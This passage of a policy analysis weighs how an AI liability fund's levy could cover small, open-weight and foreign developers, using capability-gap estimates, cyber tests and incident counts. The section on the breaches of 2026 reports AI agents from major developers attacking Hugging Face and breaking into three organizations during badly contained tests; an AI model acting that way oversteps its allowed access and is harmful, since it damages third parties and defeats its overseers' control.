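| Zhipu (China) | About $560 million from its January 2026 listing | About $43 million in 2024 |
| MiniMax (China) | About $620 million from its January 2026 listing | About $31 million in 2024 |

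Safe Superintelligence had raised six times the revenue threshold without selling anything, so a revenue test would not have covered it. A test based on research spending, like the $1 billion a year that Anthropic has proposed, could also fail to cover it. A laboratory with no sales that spread $3 billion evenly over four years would spend $750 million a year and stay below both limits.

Some of these companies are not dangerous enough to matter to a fund, and some may never train a frontier model. But three of the five could pay several million dollars a year for an assessment without much difficulty, although small developers are usually assumed to be start-ups that cannot afford a premium.

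### How far behind smaller and foreign developers are

The best evidence that smaller developers might matter comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

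If task length doubles every four months, a model four months behind the leader can do tasks half as long as the leader's, and one eight months behind can do tasks a quarter as long. A levy proportional to task length would charge the first model's developer twice as much as the second's. The two organizations that estimated the gap at four and eight months used different tests and did not compare exactly the same models, so both estimates could be right.

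Cyber tests are more relevant to a fund, since hacking is one of the clearest ways for a model to cause a large loss. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated, for cyber tasks only, that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. These findings are compatible because a few months is enough to make a big difference in performance.

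If open models stayed four to eight months behind the leading ones, an open model as skilled at hacking as the Mythos Preview of April 2026 would appear between August and December. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave companies that run critical software early access so they could fix their systems. The delay reduces the danger because it gives Mozilla and others time to repair the flaws an open model would exploit, though many hospitals and small businesses take a long time to install repairs.

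The number of capable developers matters as well as the quality of the best one, because small risks add up. CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it was behind the leading American models, but also noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

An evaluator's independence matters more when its findings determine how much a developer pays. In a release from NIST, the government agency that houses CAISI, the US commerce secretary cited an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be accurate, but a foreign developer charged a large premium after such a test would have reason to dispute it.

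### The breaches of 2026

The publicly documented breaches of 2026, however, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

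The Decoder reports that Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated summary. Families have also sued over the suicides of chatbot users. The claimed losses are unproven, but the lawsuits suggest that large developers cause a lot of harm, which is a reason to worry less about exempting small ones.

Large developers run the most agents and attract the most testing and press attention. A victim also has more reason to sue Google than a start-up with no money. Suppose four large developers had eight breaches between them and ran 99% of all agents. If small developers' agents were equally dangerous, they would cause about 0.08 breaches on average, with a 92% chance of seeing none. Even if they were ten times as dangerous, the chance of seeing none would still be about 45%.

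The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so it did not depend on OpenAI having customers. A laboratory with no revenue could cause a similar breach if its agents were skilled enough and it contained them badly. Newcomers might even take less care. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, but that prediction comes from theory and nobody has measured it.

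A fund cannot calculate a loss rate from the breaches or the capability tests, because it would also need the dollar cost of the harm and a measure of how much each developer's models were used. The tests show what a model can do, but not how often someone will use it for harm or how well the victims will be protected. Real harm occurred in the breaches, but there is no complete count of incidents, costs or use. This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that some small developers carry enough risk to matter, but it does not show that they are riskier than large ones.

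### Open weights and foreign developers

When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can profit from the model without the company's involvement. If a criminal downloads the model and uses it to shut down a hospital, the developer earns nothing from that use and may not know about it. A levy on revenue would collect nothing for that risk, and the developer could not withdraw the model afterwards.

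An open release is difficult to price because the exposure lasts. Suppose a model adds $10 million a year to the fund's expected losses. If the developer keeps it closed and withdraws it after two years, the total is $20 million. If the developer publishes the weights and the danger stays the same for ten years, the total is $100 million. But if better defenses halve the danger every year, the ten-year total is only about $20 million. The right charge for an open release therefore depends mainly on how quickly the rest of the world adapts, which the developer does not control.

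Anyone can test an open model without the developer's permission, as governments have done with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. A fund may therefore find it easier to measure the capabilities of an open model from an unwilling foreign developer than to inspect a closed model from a cooperative American one.

Collecting the levy from foreign developers is harder. A state can refuse to let a foreign developer sell there until it pays, and a developer that wants American customers may accept. But a developer that has no office or assets in the country and gives its model away can ignore the bill. Banning downloads of the model would not remove the copies that already exist.

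The fund could instead charge the businesses that run open models for paying customers, as the oil spill funds charge companies that receive oil rather than those that pump it. A cloud company that earned $100 million from hosting open models would pay a share based on the models' measured capability. This would spread the cost fairly among commercial users, but attackers who ran the model on their own computers would still pay nothing.

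### Are developers avoiding the thresholds?

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has held down its revenue or training compute to stay below a legal threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because California's rules took effect in January 2026 and New York's levy does not start until 2027, so developers have had little time to respond and little money to save. A fast-growing laboratory has no reason to turn away customers to avoid a fee of a few million dollars, but it might do so to avoid a premium of $200 million.

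Avoidance would also be hard to recognize. A developer might train a model just below 10²⁶ calculations to escape the rules, because its budget is tight or because it has a better method. DeepSeek trained V3 far below that line before California or New York had enacted their rules, so it cannot have been trying to avoid them. The study of American hog farms could detect avoidance because many farms clustered just below the size limit after the rules changed. But there are perhaps ten frontier developers in the world, so even two just below a threshold could be a coincidence.

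Regulators could make avoidance easier to detect by recording developers' revenue, training runs and affiliates before any large charge begins. If a laboratory that had trained ever larger models for three years then stopped just short of the limit, or moved its next model to a new company, regulators could at least compare the change with its earlier record.
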